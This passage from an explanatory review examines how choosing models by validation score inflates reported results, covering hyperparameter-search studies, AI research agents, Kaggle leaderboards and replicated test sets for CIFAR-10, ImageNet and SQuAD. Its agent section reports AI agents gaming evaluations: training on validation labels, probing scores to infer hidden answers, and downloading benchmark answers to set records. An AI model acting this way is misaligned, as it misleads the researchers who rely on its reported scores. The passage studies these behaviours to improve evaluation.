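| Log loss, not accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| ROC AUC, not accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| CatBoost, not Elastic Net | × 5.0 | × 15 |

The benefits of more data and repeated cross-validation are unsurprising, since both make the validation score less noisy. With 500 examples, a single validation split has only 100, so each accounts for one percentage point of accuracy. Repeated cross-validation uses all 500 for validation, each several times.

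Overtuning was more frequent with log loss and ROC AUC than with accuracy, but smaller when it occurred. Log loss depends on the probability a model gave to the correct answer, ROC AUC on how well the model ranks examples of one class above those of the other, and accuracy only on whether the answer was right. One possible reason for the lower frequency with accuracy is that scores on 100 examples often tie, so the leader changes less often.

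The learning algorithm had the largest effect on the risk of overtuning. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, is much more flexible than Elastic Net, a simple linear method. For CatBoost on a typical task with 500 examples, accuracy as the metric and a single validation split, the estimated chance of some overtuning after 500 attempts is about 72%, according to the statistical model. With 5,000 examples and repeated cross-validation, it is still 46%. Longer searches also raised the risk, but by less and less as they continued.

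Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study that chose the final setting on another set of held-out data. In tests on 118 datasets, this produced worse models because the extra set left less data for the search.

They also tested another remedy, drawing a new random validation split for every setting. With single splits and ROC AUC, this cut the odds of overtuning by about a quarter and led to better final choices. But it also widened the validation–test gap by 0.055, a large increase on ROC AUC's scale from 0 to 1. A wider gap makes sense because the chance errors in the scores are less correlated when settings are scored on different examples, so the best score tends to be more inflated. The choice can still improve because no single unrepresentative split favours the same kind of setting throughout the search. Across all metrics and validation methods, however, new splits slightly increased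 overtuning.

### Searches guided by earlier scores

Random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next settings, but most human researchers do. Bayesian optimisation, which is also automatic, fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts which settings are promising and tries one of those next. Because each choice depends on earlier scores, adaptive overfitting is possible as well as selection bias.

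In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) separated the effect of picking the best-scoring setting from the effect of using scores to guide the search. They measured the validation–test gap of every setting a search proposed, whether or not it became the best so far, and averaged it over 100 repetitions of the search. In random search, this average should stay near zero from the first attempt to the last, because the settings are proposed without regard to scores. If the average rises during Bayesian optimisation, earlier scores must be steering the search towards settings that suit this particular validation set.

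They ran both methods for 250 attempts on 64 datasets, usually with a validation set of 500 examples. The average gap rose significantly during Bayesian optimisation on 25 of 29 binary classification datasets, 16 of 19 multiclass datasets, and only 3 of 16 regression datasets. The weaker effect with more classes agrees with the theory of Feldman and colleagues.

The adaptive part of the gap was fairly small. On Adult, a census dataset, the last settings proposed had validation scores about 0.8 points too high on average, while the final winner's score was 2.2 points too high. Ten-fold cross-validation reduced these figures to 0.5 and 1.3. Across all 29 two-class datasets, the winner's score was 3.3 points too high on average, with a median of 2.3.

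Larger validation sets reduced the winner's gap less under Bayesian optimisation than under random search. On Adult, with 100 validation examples, the gap under Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as large as under random search, and with 5,000 it was 3.3 times as large. The ratio rose because random search's gap shrank rapidly as the validation set grew, while the adaptive effect shrank more slowly. Bayesian optimisation still found settings that did better on test data, even though its validation scores were more inflated.

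Schneider and colleagues found a compatible result when they compared random search with two forms of Bayesian optimisation. The odds of overtuning were 9% and 21% higher with the Bayesian methods than with random search, but overtuning was about a quarter smaller when it occurred. One of the Bayesian methods also chose significantly better settings than random search.

Agbaria (2026) fine-tuned four language models with at most 33 million parameters for a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, running 480 searches of 30 attempts each. On average, Bayesian optimisation led to larger gaps and more overtuning. This is only weak evidence against the result of Schneider and colleagues, because the searches were much shorter than theirs and Agbaria notes that the data don't meet the assumptions of the statistical tests.

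The thesis is more informative about the size of the effects. On SST, with 8,980 validation examples taken from the training data, the winner's score was 0.2 points too high on average and the loss from overtuning was 0.04 points. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no questions about a passage, with 1,257 validation examples, the winner's score was about 0.9 points too high on average and the loss was about 0.28 points. GLUE's own validation set for SST is about a tenth the size of Agbaria's, so we should expect scores on it to be more inflated.

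In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (November 2026), Witting, Yan and Viering compare search methods and report "little adaptive overfitting". Validation and test results improved together over 200 attempts. Validation results were consistently a little better, but by a similar amount for nearly all methods, which suggests that selecting the best validation result caused most of the difference.

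This conflicts less with the results of Schröder and colleagues than it appears to. Witting and colleagues checked for overfitting by comparing the validation and test curves of the leading settings. They did not track the gap between validation and test scores for every proposed setting, so they could easily have missed an adaptive effect of half a point. They also used half of each dataset's cross-validation folds for validation, which often gives a less noisy score than a single set of 500 examples.

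Witting and colleagues' searches also had much less freedom. They looked up stored results for a fixed list of candidates, 3,623 in one experiment and 201 in the other. Schröder and colleagues let Bayesian optimisation propose new combinations of settings, so it could keep adjusting a promising one to suit the validation set. The theoretical guarantee for models fixed in advance covers every candidate on a fixed list, no matter how a search uses the scores. In the smaller experiment, 200 attempts cover all but one of the 201 candidates, so every method finally chooses from almost the same set, and earlier scores can hardly affect the choice.

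## Experiments with AI agents that choose models by validation score

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly writes a training program, runs it and uses the validation score to choose what to try next, sometimes hundreds of times. Like a human researcher, and unlike an automatic search over a list of settings, it can write new code, read error messages and drop ideas that aren't working. Experimenters can also repeat a project with a fresh copy of the agent that has no record of earlier runs, which is impossible with a human researcher. They can record every attempt and score each one on test data withheld from the agent.

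### Medals in past Kaggle competitions

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested agents on the Lite version of MLE-bench, which consists of 22 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its test score would have won one on the competition's leaderboard. The researchers gave each agent 24 hours and one graphics processor, and ran the agents based on DeepSeek's R1 model 20 times per competition.

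Each of the four agents drafted some programs, picked a promising one, and used the language model to improve or repair it. Each program calculated its own validation score, normally by five-fold cross-validation. These scores guided the search, and at the end the agent submitted the program with the highest score. Two agents were greedy, meaning they always worked on the program with the highest score so far. A third used tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising programs, and the fourth used an evolutionary method that also combines programs.

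To measure how much relying on validation scores lowers performance, Toledo and colleagues chose the final model by test score instead. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 percentage points according to their results section, and by 9 to 13 according to their conclusion. Either is a large improvement, since the agents normally won medals in about 40% to 47% of runs.

When the agents used test scores throughout the search, the total gain was 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for the evolutionary agent, and 15 and 16.6 for the two greedy agents. Tree search and the evolutionary agent did no better than when they used test scores only for the final choice. Validation scores had therefore guided their search well enough, and their measured loss came from the final choice. For the greedy agents, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the loss.

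The best programs were usually near the top of the validation ranking. Toledo and colleagues recovered about ten points by counting the best test result among the three programs with the highest validation scores.

### Why choosing by test score exaggerates the loss

An oracle picks a program by its test score. Toledo and colleagues reported that same score as the oracle's result, so the result contains selection bias, this time on the test set.

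Suppose an agent has written two programs that are equally good on new data, and each independently has a 40% chance of a test score high enough for a medal. Any way of choosing between them without the test scores wins a medal 40% of the time. An oracle that chooses by test score wins whenever at least one program scores high enough, or $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time. It gains 24 percentage points even though neither program was a better choice than the other. Programs from one search tend to make the same errors, which reduces this gain, but an oracle usually has many more than two programs to choose from, which increases it. Counting the best of three submissions inflates results in the same way.

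In a different setting, *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) estimates how much of an oracle's advantage could come from luck. Its oracle picks the best of several models for each question, using their measured success rates. On the test questions of the geometry benchmark Geometry3K, the oracle beat the best single model by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sampling noise alone would have produced 0.078. On MathVista, another benchmark of math questions with images, the figures were 0.069 and 0.062. A similar comparison would be needed to tell how much of the 9 to 13 point loss on MLE-bench is avoidable.

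Toledo and colleagues found better evidence of real harm in longer runs, where the agents chose programs by validation score throughout. Over 90 hours, the medal rate of their own greedy agent peaked at about 53% and then declined. The tree-search agent began to get worse after about 50 hours. Validation scores kept rising, so the agents were replacing programs with worse ones that had higher validation scores. Schneider and colleagues would call this overtuning.

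### Fixed splits and hidden labels

Toledo and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting. Many of the same researchers later built a new agent and came to doubt that explanation. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, introduced a stricter way of scoring programs:

1. Before the search, they split the labelled data once at random, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every run uses the same split.
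2. The agent gets labels only for the training data. When it submits a program, separate software runs the program and scores its predictions on the search data. The agent sees the score but not the labels.
3. After the search, the software chooses the program with the best score on the last 10%, which has played no part until then.

They tested this with three runs on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions, using eight graphics processors and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their main measure was percentile rank, which is 100 for first place on a competition's leaderboard and 0 for last. For comparison, they ran the agent without the protocol, letting it calculate its own validation scores on splits that could change from one program to the next.

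| Average percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Without the protocol, performance stalled between 24 and 72 hours. The half-point fall is well within the standard errors of about four points, and the medal rate rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. With the protocol, the agent gained another 4.2 points, even though the protocol removed a fifth of its training data. The two versions differed by roughly 2.7 standard errors at 24 hours and 3.6 at 72 hours, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

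In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the protocol with 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but their table shows 15.0 and 19.7. They don't explain the discrepancy, which may come from how they averaged. The medal rates with the protocol all match whole numbers of medals in 90 runs, as we'd expect from three runs on each of 30 competitions. The rates without it fit 101 runs (46.5% is 47 out of 101), so some competitions probably had extra runs. Averaging over runs instead of competitions gives those competitions more weight, which could easily shift the result by a point or two, but the protocol helps a lot by either calculation.

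### Overfitting or unreliable scores

The comparison removed the fixed splits, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate data for the final choice all at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did test the effect of separate data for the final choice on its own. They compared choosing the final program by its score on the search data, which had guided the agent for up to three days, with choosing it by its score on the fresh data. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising with both methods. They conclude that "evaluation noise" caused the earlier stall, and that the agents had not overfitted their validation data in the usual sense.

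One of their examples is a bug in an agent's scoring code. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether the person would call it a tie. The program stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. As a result, the function returned an error of exactly zero, the best possible score, whatever the predictions were. A search that ranks programs by this score will always keep this one at the top. A larger validation set would not help, because the problem is the scoring code and not overfitting.

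It is less clear how much the changing splits contributed to the stall, since Schneider and colleagues found that drawing a new split for every setting sometimes led to better final choices. Bugs and other faults in self-reported scores may therefore explain more of the stall than the changing splits.

The steady improvement shows that the agent chose well, but the winning scores on the search data may still have been inaccurate. The improvement therefore gives readers little reason to trust such a score when they see one in a paper.

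Under the protocol, an oracle would still have done about four percentile points better at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours. Some of this gap is luck that no real selection method could exploit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used agents to test Arora and Zhang's idea that successful models have short descriptions. A fresh agent can stand in for the expert Arora and Zhang imagined, because it has general knowledge of machine learning and no memory of the search.

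The experiment used three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. An "explorer" searched for a good model, seeing a validation score after each attempt. Each time it reached a new best score, which the researchers call a checkpoint, a "compressor" read the explorer's log and summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A "reproducer" then trained a model using only this summary and the training data, without access to the validation data, the explorer's code or the log.

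The summary is the only route by which information about the validation set can reach the reproducer's model. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and a limit of $B$ tokens, there are at most $|V|^{B+1}$ possible summaries, so the union bound applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation score of the reproducer's model differs from its true performance by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

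For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 6 points with 50,000 validation examples and 20 points with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, because it allows for every possible string of tokens and real summaries use only a tiny fraction of them. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. If the reproducer does as well as the explorer, that is evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it doesn't guarantee the explorer's score.

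Bertran and colleagues ran this experiment on eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, photographs and text. The reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, both with 64 tokens and with 32. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Many of the summaries were ordinary. One for film reviews listed a public pretrained model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings.

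"Matched" is a lenient standard here, because the explorer's validation result could be up to 5% better in relative terms. On film reviews, reproducers with a blank summary averaged 91.1% on held-out data, and the best model in a related experiment by the same researchers scored 94.3% on validation data. The relative difference is 3.5%, so reproducers with a blank summary would have counted as matching. The same is true on the census data, with figures of 79.2% and 81.9%. These two datasets supplied eight of the 38 successes.

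The summaries clearly mattered in other cases. On simulated gene-expression data, the figures were 61.8% and 74.9%, so a blank summary would have failed by a wide margin. For a language model with about 30 non-standard design choices, performance held up when the summary was compressed to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at eight, when the summary lost details such as the batch size.

The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on held-out data. However, the validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images and an accuracy of 94%, the highest validation score among 300 equally good versions should be only about 1.0 point too high if errors are independent, and 0.6 points if $r$ is 0.6.

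### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the explorer saw only whether each model had beaten the previous best, which is one bit of information. They adapted this rule from Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which reports a rounded score. They also decided in advance to allow at most 50 submissions and seven improvements.

These limits make it easy to count what could have happened. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The model after the $j$-th improvement depends on the validation data only through the timing of the other $j-1$ improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. There are therefore at most

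$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$$

possible histories, or about 14 million for the seventh improvement. Dividing a 5% risk of error equally among the seven checkpoints gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j \times 7/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. On MNLI, the seventh model's margin would be 3.4 points and would hold for up to 50 submissions. With full scores, the corresponding guarantee is 9.5 points and holds for only 20 submissions. On RTE, the one-bit margin would still be 20 points, because 277 questions are too few to guarantee a smaller one.

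This bound covers the explorer's own models, which the bound for summaries does not. A more exact calculation nearly halves the margin when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, where the final validation accuracy was 93.9%, this calculation gives a lower bound of about 91.4% on the true accuracy.

On held-out data from all eight datasets, agents given one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores, although there were only three runs of each kind per dataset. The validation–test gaps on the five classification tasks were between 0.0 and 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest that an agent mostly chooses between quite different strategies, and that knowing which one did best is enough.

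### Seeing scores and holding labels

Different kinds of feedback on a validation set can reveal very different amounts of information. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around a language model, gives upper limits on how much several of them can reveal. Below, these limits are applied to two GLUE tasks and converted to bits.

| Feedback after each attempt | RTE (277 questions) | MNLI (9,815 questions) |
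|---|---|---|
| Whether the score improved | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The score | 8 bits | 13 bits |
| Which answers became right or wrong | 439 bits | 15,556 bits |

A public validation set gives a researcher more than any of these before the first attempt.

Bertran and colleagues put the validation examples and labels in the explorer agent's workspace and told it to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result. On every task, agents found that training on the validation data was the easiest way to raise the score. Some mixed it into the training set, and others trained only on it in a second phase.

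The test was deliberately extreme. For five of the eight datasets, the researchers also shrank the validation set, cutting CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200, and for two of those five they added wrong labels. For the other three datasets, they changed only the instructions and the agents' access to the validation labels, and agents still trained on the validation data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having the labels from the effect of being told to win by any means.

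Reproducers given 128-token summaries fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 of the overfitted checkpoints, and at six of the other 64. The reproducers had no validation data to train on and had instructions to ignore any advice to use it, so the perfect detection rate is less impressive. Still, the result suggests that a reported score should be examined more closely if a fresh agent can't get near it from a short description and the training data.

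Hiding the labels does not always protect them, because someone who can score unlimited submissions can work them out. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that submitted both possible answers to a held-out question and compared the scores to see which was right. On RTE, where each question has two possible answers, one initial score and one more for each question would reveal all 277 labels.

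Agents can overfit very small validation sets even without such tricks. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent's validation data covered six models. Over 34 attempts, its prediction error on these models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while its error on a seventh model, which it never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. After each attempt, the agent received only the validation error, but it also had access to the six models' results, so the overfitting can't be attributed to the validation scores alone.

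Agents have also used public labels without being told to win by any means. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench. One of the 11 was WSC, a pronoun task from SuperGLUE. AIRS-Bench's test set for WSC is SuperGLUE's public validation set, which the agent downloaded and trained on in all three record-beating runs. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the correct answers and looking them up. The researchers read the code the agent had written and found problems with five of the 11 records. Some were milder, such as starting from a model that had probably seen the benchmark already.

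## Evidence from competitions and newly collected test sets

In competitions and long-lived benchmarks, many people use the same evaluation data for months or years. To look for overfitting, some researchers compared the scores that competition entrants could see with scores that the organisers kept back, and others collected new test questions and ran old models on them.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

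Kaggle splits each competition's test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set, but until the deadline they see only their score on the public part. The private scores then decide the winner. The public part therefore works like a validation set with hidden labels, and the private part like a fresh test set.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private competition scores to look for adaptive overfitting. They took classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline, and kept only scoring rules that at least ten competitions used. This left 120 competitions, of which 34 were scored by accuracy, 40 by ROC AUC and 46 by three other measures. For each accuracy competition, they subtracted private accuracy from public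 accuracy and averaged the difference over all submissions. Widespread overfitting to the public part of the test set would make this average positive.

In 29 of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average difference between public and private scores was within about two points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive. The competition with the most submissions, 35,247, had nearly identical public and private scores. Results were similar for competitions with other scoring rules, although the researchers could not calculate margins of error for them from Kaggle's data.

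An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy. For this group, public and private scores differed by about a point in two of the four largest competitions. The public scores were higher than the private ones in the competition about insurance purchases and lower in the one about speech recognition.

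Roelofs and colleagues then calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce gaps as large as those observed. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top 10%, and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But some of these test sets had hundreds of thousands of items, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant. They conclude that any overfitting usually amounted to less than one point of accuracy.

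They also question whether limits on the reuse of test sets make results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle competitions normally limit daily submissions too.

### Small and non-random test sets

Five accuracy competitions had much larger average gaps, and all five had unusual test sets.

| Competition | Problem with the test set |
|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | Public and private parts were not a simple random split |
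| Brain recordings | About 4,000 recordings, but from only seven people |
| Three others | A public part of 90 items, or a private part of 100 or 209 |

On 90 items, a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 4.2 points. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove this error, because similar models share it, so a competition's average gap can be several points by chance alone.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count the five as examples of adaptive overfitting and suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set. They acknowledge that very small sets also make overfitting easier, so overfitting may have contributed to some of these gaps.

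Individual teams have overfitted to the public leaderboard. In Kaggle's Higgs boson challenge, which had close to 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its results peaked sharply on the public data, with no matching peak on the private data.

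### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested existing image classifiers on newly collected images. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points, with smaller drops for newer models. The same researchers extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, where they reproduced the widely used validation set. They closely followed the original procedures, using the same image sources and similar instructions for the people who checked the labels.

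Their new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the first and 11 to 14 on the second. To see what could cause such a fall, let $A$ be a model's measured accuracy on a set and $P$ its true accuracy on all images of that kind. Then

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) + (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}) + (P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}}).$$

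The first term contains any overfitting to the old set, the second is the difference in difficulty between old and new images, and the third is sampling error from drawing the new set. Sampling error is too small to explain the fall, since the 95% margin of error is about one point. The scores of a single model are not enough to separate overfitting from a difference in difficulty.

Testing many models let the researchers compare gains in accuracy on the old and new images. Later models come from more years of tuning on the old images. If that tuning had produced much of their apparent progress, each extra point of accuracy on the old images would come with less than a point on the new ones, and a line fitted to new accuracy against old accuracy would have a slope below 1. The actual slopes were 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

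The line fitted to the CIFAR-10 results predicts that a model with 90% accuracy on the old test set will score about 79.4% on the new images, and that a model with 95% will score about 87.9%. Both accuracies fall, but the better model's lead grows from 5 percentage points to about 8.5.

### How harder images raise the slope

In the researchers' simple model of how this could happen, each classifier has a skill level, each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties are normally distributed. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by the same amount for every classifier, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This shift lowers accuracy by many percentage points for a weak classifier but only a few for a nearly perfect one.

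Their CIFAR-10 results fit this model well. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracies.

| CIFAR-10 model | Old images | New images | Fall in points | Fall in $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| Early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

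A fixed increase in difficulty explains nearly the whole pattern, and there is no sign that newer models lost more through overfitting. The steady values in the last column are better evidence of this than the slope of 1.69. Harder images alone would raise the slope well above 1, so it could stay above 1 even if newer models had overfitted somewhat more.

On ImageNet, the same calculation gives a fall of about 0.32 for the two oldest models in the paper's summary table and 0.34 to 0.36 for the six newer ones. The difference corresponds to roughly one percentage point. Slight overfitting, luck, or a change in how much the images vary in difficulty could explain it.

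The researchers acknowledge that neither method would detect overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount. Such overfitting would inflate every published score without changing the rankings.

### A flaw in the new ImageNet set

The difficulty of the new images depended heavily on how often annotators agreed that an image matched its label. The researchers had tried to give the new set the same approval rates as the old one. In one version of the new set, annotators approved images 73% of the time on average, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old images. In another version, with an average approval rate of 93%, accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

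Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the new images were poorly matched to ImageNet's. The approval rates were noisy because only about ten annotators rated each image. The new candidates came from Flickr and probably included many unclear pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. Among images with seven approvals out of ten, those from Flickr were therefore often unclear pictures that had received too many approvals by chance, while those from ImageNet were more likely to be clear pictures that had received too few. Selecting images by a noisy measurement caused a selection bias much like the one that inflates a winning validation score.

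Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators and found an average approval rate of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. They estimated that a properly matched set would reduce the fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Overfitting or other differences between the sets could explain the remaining fall.

The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the evidence no longer shows that gains were larger on new images. It still suggests that most of the progress on ImageNet was real, since even a slope of 0.92 would mean 92% of each gain carried over to the new images.

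### New questions for SQuAD

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did a similar study of the reading-comprehension test SQuAD. They collected 7,938 new questions about Wikipedia articles and ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on them. F1 scores differed from the old test scores by 1.5 points on average, and the slope of new scores against old scores was 0.92.

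The researchers report no evidence of adaptive overfitting. That may be slightly too strong, because the slope is below 1 and the better models in their summary table mostly lost more. An older model lost 0.7 points, a version of BERT lost 1.9, and the leader, XLNet, lost 2.7. Mild overfitting could cause this pattern, but so could less consistent reference answers, which would lower the best models' scores most. Human readers, who had not tuned anything, also scored 2.7 points lower on the new questions.

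Scores fell far more when the source of the text changed. Miller and colleagues also wrote questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and the models lost an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points on them, respectively.

Their most relevant comparison for papers that report validation scores uses SQuAD's original data. The validation set has public answers, and researchers had relied on it heavily to choose models. Even so, validation scores closely matched hidden test scores, with a slope of 0.97. Only three models departed from this pattern, and their developers had trained them on the validation questions. This is good evidence that a public validation set can remain useful for years, at least when it is as large as SQuAD's, which has 10,570 questions.

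### Newer competitions and test sets

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark. Some language models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that the problems had been in their training data. Such contamination is different from adaptive overfitting, but it is a risk for any validation set with public answers.

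*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) covers 15 years of competitions and reports an average gap between public and private scores of 5% to 10%. This figure is not comparable with the result of Roelofs and colleagues because it is a percentage of the range between the best and worst public scores and ignores whether the private score was higher or lower. Chance differences therefore raise the average instead of cancelling out.

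The largest gaps again came from unusual data. One competition, on predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans, had only about 310 samples. In the M5 contest to forecast Walmart sales, the private scores covered a later period than the public ones. Many teams had multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales normally rose in June, and the public scores had encouraged this. Sales in June 2016 broke the trend, so the multiplier failed. Some of the top 100 teams fell a long way, and other teams rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

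Reports on single competitions vary widely:

- Rahat, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Volvo Discovery Challenge at ECML-PKDD 2024*, let entrants make five submissions a day, scored on 20% of the test data. The top three kept their places in the final round and scores fell by only about 2%. The final score included that same 20%, so performance on the unseen data probably fell slightly more.
- *KohakuRAG* (2026) describes a competition in which public and private scores agreed fairly well overall, but the leaders changed places and one of the top ten fell by 12.
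- *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that two entries lost 18 and 26 points on private data, while another rose from 45.45 to 63.64. It attributes these changes to the entrants' strategies. But 45.45% is 5/11 and 63.64% is 7/11, so the rise may come from only two tasks.

These results are consistent with the earlier evidence that gaps are usually small on large, randomly divided test sets and can be large elsewhere. But none of these works applies the analysis of Roelofs and colleagues to recent competitions. A common explanation for mild overfitting is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows theoretically that this behavior offers much less protection when a benchmark scores models on several criteria.

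### From large test sets to small validation sets

The reassuring results come mostly from large sets. Selection bias is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with the same search and the same accuracy, an inflation of 0.3 points on SQuAD's validation set would become about 1.9 points on RTE's 277 questions. Miller and colleagues could not have detected an inflation of 0.3 points, because the margin of error for a model on their new questions was typically 0.6 points.

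*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* reports experiments in which tuning inflated scores far more on RTE than on CIFAR-10. Schneider and colleagues describe earlier work in which scores often fell from validation to test data, especially on datasets with about 1,000 observations or fewer.

Many GLUE and SuperGLUE validation sets are similar in size to the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues treated as exceptions. Three of those competitions had public or private test splits of 90 to 209 items, and the validation sets of WNLI and CommitmentBank are even smaller. Even MNLI's validation set is just short of the suggested minimum of 10,000 items.

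Access to the labels is another difference. Kaggle entrants see only scores, whereas anyone with a public validation set can study individual mistakes or train on the answers. *TAME* (2026) reports an experiment on this, in which an automatic editor repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept each version that scored better on a small validation set. With ten items per category, the validation scores overstated the improvement in both conditions:

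| On a scale from 0 to 1 | Validation data visible | Validation data hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on validation data | 0.447 | 0.471 |
| Overstatement | 0.068 | 0.046 |
| Gain on test data | 0.379 | 0.425 |

Seeing the data was associated with more inflation and a worse final prompt. However, the variety of the editor's feedback also differed between conditions, so visibility may not be the only cause of the worse result. The SQuAD evidence suggests that most researchers don't abuse public labels, although the agents that Bertran and colleagues told to win at all costs did.

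Kaggle entrants also have an incentive that authors who report only validation scores lack: the private score decides who wins, so overfitting the public part of the test set doesn't help them. ImageNet is the most encouraging case here, because researchers tuned on its validation set and published scores on it, yet most of their progress carried over to new images.

These studies give good reason to trust broad progress on validation sets with many thousands of items, but much less reason to trust scores on sets with a few hundred, especially if the groups being compared did different amounts of model search.

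### Why stable rankings say little about half a point

The ImageNet models in the summary table ranged from 35% to 83% accuracy. Over a range that wide, even quite noisy scores will rank most models correctly. Suppose the true accuracies of many models have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each test set adds an independent random error of 0.5 points to every score. The correlation between scores on two test sets would then be 0.99. But if one model's true accuracy is half a point higher than another's, each test set would still rank the two in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

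The top of the ImageNet ranking changed when models were tested on newly collected images. PNASNet led NASNet-Large by 82.9% to 82.5% on the original images, but both scored 72.2% on the new ones. NASNet-Large rose from fourth place to first, and PNASNet fell from first to third.

A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee that individual gains are real either. In this invented example, four papers each report an improvement of half a point:

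| | True accuracy | Luck | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Paper A | 80 | +0.5 | 80.5 |
| Paper B | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Paper C | 81 | +0.5 | 81.5 |
| Paper D | 82 | 0 | 82 |

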